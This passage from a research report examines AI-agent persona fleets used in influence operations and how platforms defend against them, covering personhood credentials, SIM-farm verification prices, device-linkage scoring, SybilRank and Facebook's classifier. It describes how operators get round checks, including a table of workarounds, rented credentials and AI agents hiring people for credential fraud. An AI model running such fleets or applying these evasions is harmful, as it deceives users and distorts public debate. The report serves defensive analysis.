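These results concern persuasion, and even there they are tentative, since language models may be easier to persuade than people. Agents also made up 29% of the participants, which is plausible in a single comment thread but unlikely across a platform. More importantly, He and colleagues argue that detection is difficult, but they did not run a detector on their simulated fleet. Their claim that agents can withdraw and leave "no traceable presence" is also doubtful, because a platform can keep an account's records after it becomes inactive. Late detection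 would still expose the fleet, although it might not reverse the change in opinion.

As remedies, He and colleagues recommend looking at synchronised posting, response delays, unusual clusters of accounts and sudden shifts in a population's opinion. Much of this advice resembles Meta's. They firmly predict that detectors which examine only the text will fail, but Meta does not rely on the text. The two views are closer than their language suggests, and differ mainly over how long the remaining signals will keep working.

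### Checking people at the door

A platform could also ask for proof of a real person at sign-up instead of trying to recognise fakes. This approach is attractive because it doesn't get harder as models get better at writing. Today, adding another persona to a fleet costs the operator little more than the accounts it uses. If each persona needed a different person to enrol, an operator with a thousand personas would need a thousand people, and running a fleet would again be as laborious as it was for the Internet Research Agency.

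Proposals differ in how much a user must reveal. A real-name rule requires users to give their legal identity. A personhood credential is a digital token showing that its holder enrolled as a unique person, without revealing who they are. Schroeder and colleagues favour personhood credentials. They count stronger proof of where posts come from "among the most promising ways to raise the cost of mass manipulation", and suggest letting verified people post anonymously, with repeat checks in case someone has hijacked the account.

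They also suggest a symbolic subscription fee. At a dollar a month, the 10,000 accounts that IntelEye bought would cost $10,000 a month to keep. That expense would be negligible for a government but might matter to a small firm. It is also harder to disguise 10,000 payments than 10,000 email addresses.

Verification works only if a platform has something reliable to check and nearly every genuine user can pass. Schroeder and colleagues point out that millions of people online have no identification and that biometric checks, such as face or iris scans, create privacy risks. The proof must also be hard to buy or steal. IntelEye bought its accounts ready-made, and sellers would presumably start offering verified ones. The policy could still work, because its purpose is to raise the price of accounts, but it would fail if enough people rented out their credentials to bring the price back down.

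Verification also does little about hidden control of real people. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes a Russian operation built around a sham research centre in Latin America. The centre had real employees, according to the headline of CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI found evidence that the employees did not know they were working for a Russian group. Each of them could have proved to any platform that they were a real and unique person.

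### The harm to genuine users

One objection to linkage and verification, which affect everyone on a platform, is that fleet operators can adapt to them more easily than ordinary people can. An operator who loses an account can buy another, but a user banned by mistake may lose customers, friends and years of photographs. Operators can also rent new phone numbers and internet connections, while a family sharing one tablet, or shelter residents sharing one connection, will continue to look suspicious. Coordination detectors are a particular problem for political organisers, who openly do what these detectors are built to find.

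The privacy objection is more serious in one respect, because it would apply even to a detector that never made a mistake. Suppose a civil servant has an account under her own name and an anonymous one on which she reports corruption, and uses the same phone for both. A platform that links accounts by device would have a record identifying her as the whistleblower. Even if the platform has no interest in her, a hacker or her government might. Schroeder and colleagues make a similar point about real-name rules, which may deter bots but endanger dissidents, activists and whistleblowers who need anonymity to speak safely.

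The suspicion that fakes are everywhere can also harm people. Schroeder and colleagues warn that false accusations of being a bot can be used to discredit real people. DiResta saw something like this happen after X announced the Chinese bot farm. Politicians soon talked as if all 200,000 accounts, not just 200, had been manufacturing opposition to data centres, even though many Americans really are worried about electricity prices and the grid. DiResta compares this to the mistake that some on the American left made with "Russian bots" after 2016.

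In the United States, the objection is also about free speech. Sarah Rogers, the State Department's under secretary for public diplomacy, has accused a former office of the department, the Global Engagement Center, of "censorship-by-proxy" during the 2020 election. She prefers to answer propaganda with exposure and counterspeech. DiResta has a stake in the dispute because she helped run the research partnership that supposedly acted as the proxy. She says the office sent the partnership 15 tips relevant to its election work, 13 of which mentioned foreign state media, and did not ask anyone to censor anything in any of them. By her account, the partnership considered nine worth passing to a platform. If that is right, the scale was tiny, but someone who thinks a government should never send such tips will still object.

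Whether linkage does more harm than the fleets depends on how many genuine users it flags and what happens to them next. The banks' experience is concerning because most applicants who fail the Social Security check are probably genuine. But those applicants can usually offer other evidence, and platforms could give flagged users a similar option. Schroeder and colleagues recommend that companies promptly disclose when they flag an account for coordinated behaviour and have a process for correcting mistakes. They also propose "AI shields" that would label suspicious posts for readers who opt in, scoring the posts locally to protect privacy. However, prompt disclosure would also show operators which accounts to abandon.

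### How much effect the fleets have

DiResta judges these campaigns by the rule that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact". Her best example is a set of posts that Twitter gave researchers in October 2022. They came from six fake networks that had targeted the American midterm elections, three of which Twitter had connected to China and three to Iran. Of the networks' 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84%) received no likes. The remaining 16% may overstate real users' interest, since accounts in a fleet often like each other's posts.

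Several later findings support this. DiResta reports that OpenAI found no evidence that "Data Center Bandwagon", one of the Chinese campaigns it exposed in June 2026, had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an elaborate operation that had a fake institute and its own index of national "sovereignty" but seems to have reached relatively small audiences. In *Cheap Tricks* (2025), Sadek and Fulde-Hardy write that researchers had expected AI to make influence campaigns more sophisticated. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found that AI had instead helped campaigns produce more material faster, which their subtitle calls "AI slop".

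Jacob Shapiro, a political scientist, told a seminar summarised in CREST's *Disinformation* (2025) that people often overstate the impact of such campaigns, and that there was little evidence of language models amplifying propaganda. He also said that only China and Russia were still launching new operations. The Iranian campaigns of 2026 have made that last claim out of date, and the others may soon be out of date too.

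If the effects are small, an exaggerated response can do more damage than the campaigns. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* warns that inflated accounts of AI's effect on elections could produce poor policy and reduce trust in democracy. This is a reason for restraint with measures that burden everybody, such as compulsory identification, but hardly a reason to leave fake accounts alone. DiResta thinks failed operations are still worth disrupting, partly because a network left in place can build up legitimacy. She would also like platforms to share the data again. Between 2019 and 2024 her former group, the Stanford Internet Observatory, published more than 70 analyses of platform takedowns and influence operations, some of which mainly found that a frightening campaign had no audience.

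The best evidence on the other side comes partly from Darren Linvill, who also found that nobody had engaged with the data-centre posts. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with Linvill and Patrick Warren, his co-director at Clemson's Media Forensics Hub, about their new study of a Russian campaign known as Storm-1516. The campaign invented stories about extravagant purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, including a villa in Egypt, a Bugatti, and a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery for his wife. Hardly anyone had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before, so Linvill and Warren could measure that story's spread by counting the posts on X that contained both words. They tracked 11 stories this way over a year and a half. In the week after it appeared, a story averaged about 8% of all posts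 about Zelenskyy.

Eight percent of the conversation is a large share, but the count includes posts that mock or debunk the story and posts from the campaign's own accounts. Linvill and Warren also chose stories that were already well documented, which were probably the more successful ones. Nor does the share of posts measure how many people changed their minds. Linvill's response is that Russia mostly wants to change what people talk about, since policymakers may mistake the talk for public opinion. A study of voters' beliefs would not measure that effect.

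Likes can also be the wrong measure. CNA reports that Iranian operators used ChatGPT to edit and pitch nearly 100 articles, which real news outlets published under the names of invented journalists. Shortly before the 2026 midterms, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from a Russia-linked fake video about James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* presents this as credibility that no social media post could match. Schroeder and colleagues describe a pro-Kremlin network of websites that seem to exist mainly to supply text to programs that collect training data for AI models. Such a site could serve this purpose without any human readers.

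None of these successes depended mainly on a large fleet of personas. Storm-1516 usually spread its stories through social media influencers, the Iranians needed a few plausible bylines, and the Talarico story began with one video. In a simulation, He and colleagues found something similar. Among 200 simulated users, 20 agents had no detectable effect, but in a group of 50, a single agent whose posts everybody saw raised its side's share from about 10% to 43%. The size of the audience seems to matter more than the number of personas. That strengthens the case for concentrating on the fake accounts that people read, rather than burdening millions of users to find every one. Still, nearly all of this evidence comes from before agents could run whole campaigns, and DiResta leaves open what effect the newer agents will have.

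### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions of fact and judgement.

1. Is there a usable record to check? Verification needs a source of information that the applicant does not control, and another way in for genuine people who are missing from it.
2. Do fleets still share devices, phone numbers and internet connections? Meta's confidence depends heavily on this. If operators can separate their accounts for a few cents each, linkage will mostly find families and shelters.
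3. Do a fleet's histories or joint behaviour give it away? Aged accounts are a threat to the first kind of evidence and varied posts to the second. He and colleagues' strongest claim requires both to fail.
4. What error rate is tolerable? The answer depends on how rare fabricated accounts are, on what a platform does to the accounts it flags, and on how much harm the fleets would otherwise do.
5. Can companies pool their data acceptably? A fleet spread thinly over several platforms may look harmless on each, like the fraudster who uses a phone number once at each of forty banks. Pooling would expose the pattern, but it could also connect the whistleblower's accounts across every service she uses.

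## Whether accounts can be checked against an official record

Most social media platforms have no equivalent of the banks' check with the Social Security Administration. They never ask for an official identity number, many do not require a legal name, and a platform with users in 150 countries would need an agency in each one to agree to confirm identities. Platforms use substitutes, most of which rely on a check already made by another organization, such as a mobile carrier, card company or passport office.

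### What each substitute proves

| Check | What passing it shows | How a fleet operator gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number | Somebody could read a text message sent to that number | Buys the code from a vendor |
| Payment card | A card company accepted somebody as a customer | Uses virtual cards, or cards in synthetic identities' names |
| Identity document with a face check | Somebody submitted a plausible document and a matching face | Generates the images, or buys photographs of real people |
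| Government digital wallet | A state issued identity data to the wallet's holder | Pays holders to use their wallets |
| Personhood credential | A person enrolled, and has not used up their accounts on this service | Pays holders to open accounts |

A site that verifies accounts by credit card relies on the bank's identity check, so it will accept a synthetic identity that the bank has mistakenly given a card. The ring with 7,000 synthetic identities could have used any of its credit cards to verify an online account. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) add in *Personhood credentials* that operators can use virtual card numbers, and that charging a fee burdens poorer users most.

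The strength of a document check depends on what the platform can read. Electronic passports and some national identity cards contain a chip holding a face image and personal details, cryptographically signed by the issuing state. A phone can read the chip, and a forger would have to break the signature to fake its contents. Many American identity cards have no comparable chip, so the applicant photographs the card and takes a selfie. Adler and colleagues report that AI tools can produce a realistic selfie of anyone holding what looks like a driving licence, and that criminals sell photographs of real people holding up their passports. In 2024, American motor-vehicle agencies offered a service that compared a licence's details, but not its photograph, with official records.

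Official accuracy figures for face recognition are not enough to judge how well such a check works. A false match rate measures how often software mistakes one person's face for another's. Adler and colleagues quote a warning from NIST, the US standards agency, that this rate "does not account for spoofing attacks", so software with a very low rate might still accept an AI-generated face. The rate also leaves out genuine applicants the software rejects, perhaps because of a poor camera or an old photograph. Adler and colleagues give no figure for those rejections but warn that accuracy may differ between demographic groups.

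Document checks also reveal far more than a platform needs to confirm that a user is a person. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) cites a study of age checks in American states that require them. One company served more than 60% of the websites that verified ages, and it often collected a face photograph, a government identity document and the name of the site the person wanted to visit.

### What a thousand phone numbers cost

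Most platforms verify new users by texting them a code to type in. Vendors openly sell these verifications. They run "SIM farms", collections of thousands of SIM cards, and give the buyer a phone number and the code sent to it. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of a verification in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms. The averages below are from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The country prices cover the year to July 2025.

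| Average for | One verification | 1,000 verifications |
|---|---|---|
| X or Instagram, worldwide | $0.10 | $100 |
| TikTok or LinkedIn, worldwide | $0.11 | $110 |
| Telegram, worldwide | $0.89 | $890 |
| WhatsApp, worldwide | $1.02 | $1,020 |
| Russian numbers, all platforms | $0.08 | $80 |
| British numbers, all platforms | $0.10 | $100 |
| American numbers, all platforms | $0.26 | $260 |
| Australian numbers, all platforms | $3.24 | $3,240 |
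| Japanese numbers, all platforms | $4.93 | $4,930 |

Phone verification for the 10,000 accounts that IntelEye bought would have cost about $1,000, at ten cents each. Finished accounts with some history presumably cost more, and an operator also pays for internet connections and replacing accounts that platforms close.

Failed attempts can also raise the price of verifying an account. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's phone numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. If a vendor charged the average American price for every attempt, 1,000 successes would cost about $1,240 at the lower rate and $290 at the higher one. The researchers attribute much of the difference to the type of SIM. Virtual numbers often carry data that identifies them as belonging to a business messaging service, and many platforms block them.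 A number on a physical SIM card is much harder to distinguish from an ordinary customer's.

Fake accounts are expensive in Japan and Australia because SIM cards cost more there and buyers must show photo identification. The carrier in effect does the record check that the platform cannot. But a platform that accepts numbers from every country gains little from one country's strict rules, because the operator can buy elsewhere. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, points out that a Facebook account registered in Russia can post about American elections without most users noticing. WhatsApp and Telegram show the number to other users, so an operator on those platforms needs local numbers. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram, but the researchers found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram. They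 suspect that influence operations caused the rise, although scammers and over-eager campaigns might also buy accounts before an election.

Governments can change these prices. Britain passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025. Russia banned registering accounts on other people's behalf, and by September 2025 vendors had stopped selling Russian numbers, so the $80 in the table is out of date. They kept selling numbers from other countries.

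### How a personhood credential works

Adler and colleagues proposed the personhood credential as a check that would be much harder to buy in bulk and would reveal less than an identity document. They drew on research into anonymous credentials dating to the 1980s. Several of them worked at OpenAI or Microsoft, and DiResta was another coauthor. OpenAI has an indirect interest in the idea because its co-founder Sam Altman also co-founded the company behind World ID, a system of this kind. The paper says it does not endorse World ID or any other system.

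Suppose Leila wants to join an online forum that accepts credentials from her country's tax office. She first enrols with the office, which checks that she is a real person and has not enrolled before. Her tax number is enough for this, but other issuers might scan a fingerprint or iris, or ask people who have already enrolled to vouch for her. Vouching is weak evidence that someone has not enrolled before, since a person with two separate circles of friends may be able to enrol twice. Leila's phone then creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which the tax office adds to a list of valid keys. The office can mark her tax number as used without recording which key is hers.

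When the forum asks for Leila's credential, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows the forum that she holds the private key to one of the public keys on the tax office's list and reveals nothing else. If the list has ten million keys, the forum learns only that she is one of ten million people.

So far Leila could prove this a thousand times and open a thousand accounts. To prevent that, the phone also calculates a tag:

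tag = F(private key, name of the service)

Nobody can practically run the function F backwards to recover the key. The same key and the same forum always give the same tag, so the forum will recognise a second registration. A dating site gets a different tag. Without Leila's private key, nobody can tell that the two tags belong to one person, even if the forum, the dating site and the tax office pool their records. The proof also covers the tag, so she can't make one up.

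The forum may decide to allow several accounts per credential and to accept several issuers. The most accounts one person can open is then the sum, over the accepted issuers, of the accounts allowed per credential. Porcelli derives a similar bound. It determines how many people a fleet operator would have to recruit:

| Accepted issuers | Accounts per credential | People needed for 1,000 personas |
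|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 | 334 |
| 3 | 3 | 112 |

The strictest rule is the best defence against fleets, but it would force the whistleblowing civil servant to choose between her named account and her anonymous one. It would also affect many people with more ordinary reasons for a second account. According to Porcelli, Meta estimates that about 10% of its monthly active users are duplicate accounts. Adler and colleagues favour several issuers, so that nobody has to trust any one institution, and leave open whether people should have a right to more than one verified account.

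A personhood credential limits how many accounts one operator can control, and this common control causes most of the political harm. It does not show whether a program writes the posts or whether the name on the account is real. It also does not hide the phone's internet address or other traces, so a platform that links accounts by device could still connect the civil servant's two accounts.

### What people can use in late 2026

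World ID is the most widely used personhood system. World, the project that issues it, scans people's irises with a device called the Orb. Porcelli reports that, by World's own count, it has verified about 18 million people, up from 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. In October 2026, World opened its app for download in more than 150 countries, but EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) notes that the "Proof of Human" still requires visiting an Orb.

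Dina (2026), in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*, reports that the money is meant to expand World ID on Zoom, Tinder and Docusign. World has also launched tools for banks that combine the credential with checks on AI agents, according to Singal (2026), in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*. These checks make sense because the credential tolerates automation, and a bank may be willing to deal with an agent if it knows that a real customer is behind it. Privacy remains a difficulty, and several governments have investigated or restricted World's collection of biometric data, although some later lifted their restrictions.

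European Union law instead requires every member state to offer residents a free digital identity wallet, a phone app that holds official documents, by 24 December 2026. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reports that only three of the 27 countries had delivered one by mid-September. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reports that a Latvian official, Gatis Ozols, said in December that practically no country would meet the deadline. The European Commission has not finished the requirements for certifying wallets, so both statements can be true if the three early wallets are still uncertified.

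Even a finished wallet would not yet be a personhood credential. Porcelli explains that a service which receives the identity data directly can recognise the same person on later visits, and that several services can compare what they received. *eIDAS2, the EUDI wallet and the GDPR (III)*, an analysis by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), argues that letting users choose which details to show protects their privacy enough only if services also cannot link one showing to another. Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reports warnings from digital rights groups that the safeguards are not ready and that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track.

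The wallet can instead give the user a separate pseudonym for each service, which serves a similar purpose to the tag. But the current design lets a user hold several pseudonyms at one service, delete them and create more, so one person could register a thousand times. *A Brief Note on Cryptographic Pseudonyms for Anonymous Credentials* (2025) suggests capping the number per person as a possible secondary goal, to stop a few people from running many troll accounts. Porcelli reports that the wallet's designers have kept such a cap as a requirement, but the current design does not support it.

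Porcelli proposes a way to use the wallets sooner. A registered issuer would check a person's wallet once per period and sign a limited number of anonymous tokens without seeing them. The person's browser would spend one token at each site it visited. This could work for reading, but the tokens contain no service-specific tag, so a site could not recognise a banned visitor who came back with a new token. Porcelli accepts that comments and votes would need the tag. The scheme is therefore poorly suited to social media until the wallets improve.

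### Lending and selling credentials

Leila's credential shows that she enrolled, but she could open an account and hand it to a stranger's AI agent a minute later. Porcelli cites the best-documented example, Idena, which verified people by having them all take a test at the same time. Many accounts ended up in hidden pools, and the "puppeteers" behind most of these pools used other people's keys, sometimes for a fee and sometimes for nothing. In May 2022, 23 entities held roughly 40% or more of all accounts. Idena had only a few thousand members, and its cryptocurrency probably made keys more tempting to collect than forum logins would be. But the puppeteers were collecting keys before AI agents could make much use of the accounts.

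People will also do this work for hire. Porcelli cites a study of a marketplace where AI agents offer to pay human workers for tasks that include credential fraud and getting past login checks. The median payment was $25. If a verified account cost that much, 1,000 would cost $25,000, compared with $100 for the same number of phone verifications on X. The price could be very different, since $25 may not be typical for this task. A government could easily afford either sum, but any of the hundreds of strangers it recruited could inform on the operation.

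Adler and colleagues accept that some people will sell their credentials, but argue that the limit per person keeps the damage small. A seller can supply only a few accounts per service, and gives up the chance to use those accounts herself. Tags are separate for each service, though, so someone who never uses X can sell her place there and keep her places everywhere else. The limit makes accounts scarce, but they may still be fairly cheap on a platform that many people have no interest in joining.

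Their second reply is to make credentials expire. If credentials last a month, an operator has to buy new ones every month, and 1,000 accounts at $25 each would cost $300,000 a year, though sellers might discount repeat purchases. Genuine users would also have to renew every month, and Adler and colleagues worry about that burden, especially for older people who find the technology difficult. Expiry can also weaken bans. In the ideal version of Porcelli's design, tags change at the end of each period, so a platform can keep a banned person out only until then.

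Revocation works best when tags last, because a platform that catches an account breaking its rules can then block the tag and stop the person behind it from registering again. This would be a big improvement on closing accounts that cost ten cents to replace. The platform must still detect the abuse first, so a credential makes detection more useful but does not replace it. Errors would also do more harm, since a user banned by mistake could not register again either. Adler and colleagues acknowledge this and ask platforms to make their rules easy to find and understand.

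Lost phones are another problem. If Leila loses hers, she needs a new key, which produces new tags. Unless the tax office cancels the old key, every lost phone would let her open another set of accounts. To cancel it, the office has to know which key was hers, but the design is meant to avoid storing that information. Adler and colleagues suggest backup codes, or short expiry periods so that a lost key soon stops working, but they don't claim to have a complete solution.

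### People who cannot enrol

According to figures that Adler and colleagues cite, about 850 million people have no official identity document and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. A social network that required government credentials would shut out any of these people who wanted to join. An iris scan requires no documents, but people must be able to get to an Orb. The European wallet excludes people who live outside the EU and anyone without a suitable device.

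Platforms could make the credential optional and treat accounts without one as more suspicious. Whether this helps depends on how many genuine users enrol. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 accounts are fabricated. If none of those 50 has a credential and 2% of genuine users do, 981 accounts lack one and 5.1% of them are fabricated, barely above the 5% among all accounts. The 18 million people with a World ID would make up less than 2% of a platform with a billion users, even if all of them joined. If 90% of genuine users had a credential, 145 accounts would lack one and 34% of those would be fabricated. Lacking a credential would then be a useful reason to look more closely at an account, but two-thirds of the accounts without one would still be genuine.

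An optional label may be of some use before then, since readers could choose to see only verified accounts. But Adler and colleagues warn that readers might then dismiss honest people who prefer not to enrol, and that a hostile government could silence critics by denying them credentials. With the European wallet, a state could stop a person from getting new tokens by revoking their identity data, though Porcelli notes that tokens already issued would work until the period ended.

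A government that runs fleets could also issue credentials for people who do not exist. The cryptography would not reveal this, because it proves only that a key is on the issuer's list. Porcelli proposes that platforms stop accepting credentials from a dishonest issuer. If that issuer were Iran, whose state-backed groups ran agent fleets in 2026, this would also shut out genuine Iranians who had no other credential.

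## Whether fleets still share devices, numbers and connections

A platform that cannot verify people at sign-up can still look for links between its accounts, as banks do. It has an advantage over a bank because it sees a device at every login, not just once when someone applies. But while a ring of synthetic identities needs addresses for its bank cards, online personas receive nothing by post, so the platform has no shared address to find. The personas in a fleet may still share devices, phone numbers and internet connections.

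### How shared details become ties

Imagine each account as a point, with a tie between any two accounts that have a detail in common. Most of these ties would be meaningless. A mobile network may route 50,000 customers through one internet address, and that address alone would create 1.25 billion ties. Rare details should therefore count for more, and a simple formula illustrates how:

weight = log10(N ÷ k)

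N is the number of accounts on the platform, and k is the number that share the detail. If two accounts are unrelated, the chance that the second shares a particular detail with the first is about k in N. The weight expresses how unlikely that coincidence is, in powers of ten. On a platform with a million accounts, the weights are as follows.

| Shared detail | Accounts sharing it (k) | Chance of coincidence | Weight |
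|---|---|---|---|
| Internet address of a mobile network | 50,000 | 1 in 20 | 1.3 |
| Internet address of a public library | 500 | 1 in 2,000 | 3.3 |
| Phone running a small fleet | 40 | 1 in 25,000 | 4.4 |
| Family tablet | 4 | 1 in 250,000 | 5.4 |

When two accounts share several details, the platform can add up the weights only if the details are independent. Accounts on the same phone usually share an internet address too, because the phone connects through it, so adding both weights counts the shared phone twice. A bank makes the same mistake when it treats the Mexican engineer's five odd details as five separate pieces of evidence.

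The formula gives the family's tie more weight than the fleet's because only four accounts share the family's device, while forty share the fleet's. That result is correct, since the weight measures only how strongly accounts are connected, and the family's accounts are connected. To judge whether any accounts are fake, the platform has to look at the whole group.

### From ties to groups

The simplest way to group accounts is to ignore ties below some threshold, say 4, and put all accounts linked by a chain of the remaining ties in the same group. Suppose an operator runs 40 accounts on one phone and 40 on another, and one account has been on both. This method puts all 79 accounts in one group, even though most pairs of accounts across the two phones share no device.

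Chains can also add unrelated people to a group. Suppose the operator once opened one of the accounts on a repair shop's test phone, where 30 customers had also logged in. That phone's ties have a weight of 4.5, so the group grows to 109 accounts, including those of the 30 innocent customers.

Community detection reduces this problem by looking for groups with many ties inside them and few to the outside. The Louvain method, a common choice, starts with each account as its own group and merges neighbouring groups that are closely connected. It then treats each merged group as a single point and repeats. In this example it would probably separate the repair shop's customers from the fleet, because only one account connects them, and split the fleet in two for the same reason. A platform that closes accounts automatically has good reason to prefer these smaller groups, though an investigator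 who will check every account by hand may prefer the larger one.

### Spreading trust through friendships

Fake accounts that share no equipment may still have unusual friendships. SybilRank, a system from 2012, looks for accounts with few connections to people whom the platform knows to be genuine. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, describe how it works:

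1. Staff check a small number of accounts by hand, and the system divides a fixed amount of trust among the genuine ones.
2. In each round, every account divides all its trust equally among its friends and receives a share of theirs.
3. After a limited number of rounds, the system divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks the accounts. The lowest are the most suspicious.

The method relies on fakes having few genuine friends, so little trust reaches them in the early rounds. It has to stop early because trust eventually evens out. Dividing each account's trust by its number of friends prevents popular accounts from ranking high just because they receive trust from many people.

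Cao and colleagues illustrate this with a group of five genuine accounts and a group of four fakes, with one friendship linking the two groups. Two genuine accounts start with 324 units of trust each. The third column below gives each account's trust per friend after four rounds. The last column repeats the calculation with three more friendships between the groups, so that each fake has one genuine friend.

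| Account | Friends at first | Trust per friend, one friendship with a fake | Trust per friend, four such friendships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, trusted at the start | 3 | 43.7 | 23.6 |
| Genuine, trusted at the start | 2 | 46.5 | 25.4 |
| Genuine | 3 | 48.0 | 24.1 |
| Genuine | 2 | 46.0 | 22.0 |
| Genuine, the fakes' first friend | 3 | 30.0 | 21.0 |
| Fake, with a genuine friend from the start | 3 | 18.0 | 19.1 |
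| Fake | 3 | 5.3 | 21.2 |
| Fake | 3 | 5.3 | 19.8 |
| Fake | 2 | 6.0 | 18.1 |

With one friendship between the groups, every genuine account ranks well above every fake. With four, the gap disappears and one fake outranks a genuine user. Nine accounts are too few to predict results on a real platform, but the weakness is general. Cao and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the number of fakes ranking above genuine users is at most proportional to the number of friendships between fakes and genuine users times the logarithm of the network's size. This guarantee is useful if a fleet of thousands has a few dozen genuine friends in total, but nearly useless if each persona has ten.

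In a larger simulation, Cao and colleagues attached 5,000 fakes to a sample of 10,000 Facebook accounts. When the fakes had 1,500 friendships with genuine users, fewer than one for every three fakes, a random genuine account ranked above a random fake only 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### The test at Tuenti

SybilRank did much better on a real platform. Cao and colleagues ran it on the complete friendship network of Tuenti from August 2011, which had 11.3 million accounts and 1.4 billion friendships. Tuenti was then Spain's largest social network. Tuenti staff then inspected samples of accounts from the bottom of the ranking.

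All of the 2,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked lowest were fake. Tuenti's staff also checked 100 random accounts from each successive block of 50,000. Nearly all the accounts sampled from the lowest block were fake, as were about 90% across the lowest 200,000. Above that point the share fell sharply to about 50% and then to about 10%. Only about 5% of the accounts that staff inspected after user complaints were fake. Cao and colleagues estimated that finding 180,000 fakes would take 570 hours of work with SybilRank and 10,300 hours with user reports.

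These are precision figures. Cao and colleagues also estimated how many fakes SybilRank missed, but Tuenti kept that number confidential, so the test has no published recall. The researchers attribute the steep fall in precision above 200,000 to fakes that had befriended many real users, and call this the method's limitation.

Tuenti also suited the test unusually well. It was invitation-only, so each new fake began with a tie to whoever had invited it, often another fake. Most of the fakes that SybilRank caught were spammers, who need many accounts that take little effort to create and have little reason to cultivate friends. Before running SybilRank, Cao and colleagues set aside very new accounts, because genuine newcomers also have few friends. Doing the same on X might have meant never checking the data-centre accounts there, which lasted only two or three posts.

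In *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2014) studied fake accounts on Renren, a Chinese social network that anybody could join. Cao and colleagues report that 70% of those accounts had no connection to another fake, so any friends they had were genuine users. This is close to the opposite of what SybilRank assumes.

### Genuine communities that look fake

In *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses*, Viswanath, Post and colleagues (2010) had already compared four earlier detectors that also start from a trusted account. All four did much the same thing despite their different mathematics. Each identified the close-knit community around the trusted account and ranked its members above everybody else, which is a problem for genuine users outside that community.

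This works if all genuine users form one community, but they seldom do. Viswanath and colleagues built a series of artificial networks, each with 512 genuine accounts and 256 fakes. Across the series, they moved friendships until the genuine accounts formed two groups of 256 with almost no links between them. As those links became rarer, the detectors' rankings fell to little better than chance, because genuine accounts in the far group looked as remote as the fakes. In tests on eight real networks, including Facebook friendships and scientific co-authorships, the detectors also performed worse the more sharply a network divided into communities, with a correlation of −0.81.

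On a real platform, the far group might be recent immigrants who mostly befriend each other, or speakers of a minority language. Banks' checks also tend to fail immigrants, though for a different reason.

SybilRank was partly an answer to this criticism. Cao and colleagues used the Louvain method to find 595 communities within Tuenti, inspected four accounts in each, and placed trust on those that proved genuine. A community with a trusted member then doesn't depend on trust spreading from outside. This approach relies on finding the right communities, though, and a small group inside a larger one may still contain no trusted account.

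### Facebook's combined approach

By 2021, Facebook was using devices, internet addresses and friendships together. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021), written mostly by Facebook employees, describes a system that classifies an account using what it is connected to, including friends, groups, photos, devices and internet addresses. For a device, the system might use the number of accounts on it and the ages of those accounts. For a friend, it might use the number of friend requests that friend has sent. It can also examine the friends of friends.

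The system ignores the account's own behaviour because its operator controls it. An operator can decide how many friend requests a persona sends, but not how many its real friends send. Xu and colleagues calculate more than 20,000 such features for each account, and a model learns which ones matter, so the system doesn't need a fixed formula like log10(N ÷ k). For example, if a script registers hundreds of accounts through one internet address, the features of that address and of the other accounts registered there make the batch easy to detect.

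Human reviewers' verdicts are accurate but expensive, so Facebook trained the model in two stages. It first trained a neural network on tens of millions of accounts that simpler rules or user reports had labelled abusive, and on a much larger sample presumed genuine. It then trained a second model, which used what the network had learned, on 240,000 accounts that reviewers had labelled.

Its recall depended greatly on which accounts Xu and colleagues tested, even with precision fixed at 95%.

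| Accounts tested | Recall at 95% precision |
|---|---|
| Random sample of all accounts, including those other systems had caught | 98% |
| Accounts that had passed Facebook's early checks | 50% |

The first figure is high because most abusive accounts are easy to catch. The second is more relevant to a careful fleet, but it comes from a test set in which half the accounts were abusive. If 5% of accounts were abusive, the same threshold would have a precision of only about 50%.

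Facebook evidently used a stricter threshold in practice, since reviewers who checked the flagged accounts over a month found that precision never fell below 97%. Xu and colleagues estimate that 5.2% of active accounts would have been abusive without the system, compared with 3.8% with it. So in every 10,000 active accounts, the system caught about 140 of the 520 abusive ones that other systems had missed (27% recall) and wrongly flagged about four. That is impressive for the hardest cases, but 380 abusive accounts remained. "Abusive" also included spam, scams and hacked accounts belonging to real people, so these figures do not measure how well the system found political personas.

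Xu and colleagues write that attackers used to adapt to new detectors within hours, but that Facebook had received no reports of adaptation to this one after more than two years. That is encouraging, though an operator who adapted successfully might not have appeared in any report. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that the system has little data on accounts that have few connections or are rarely active, which they consider less harmful. That is reasonable for spam accounts but less so for sleeper accounts.

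### Agents that make friends

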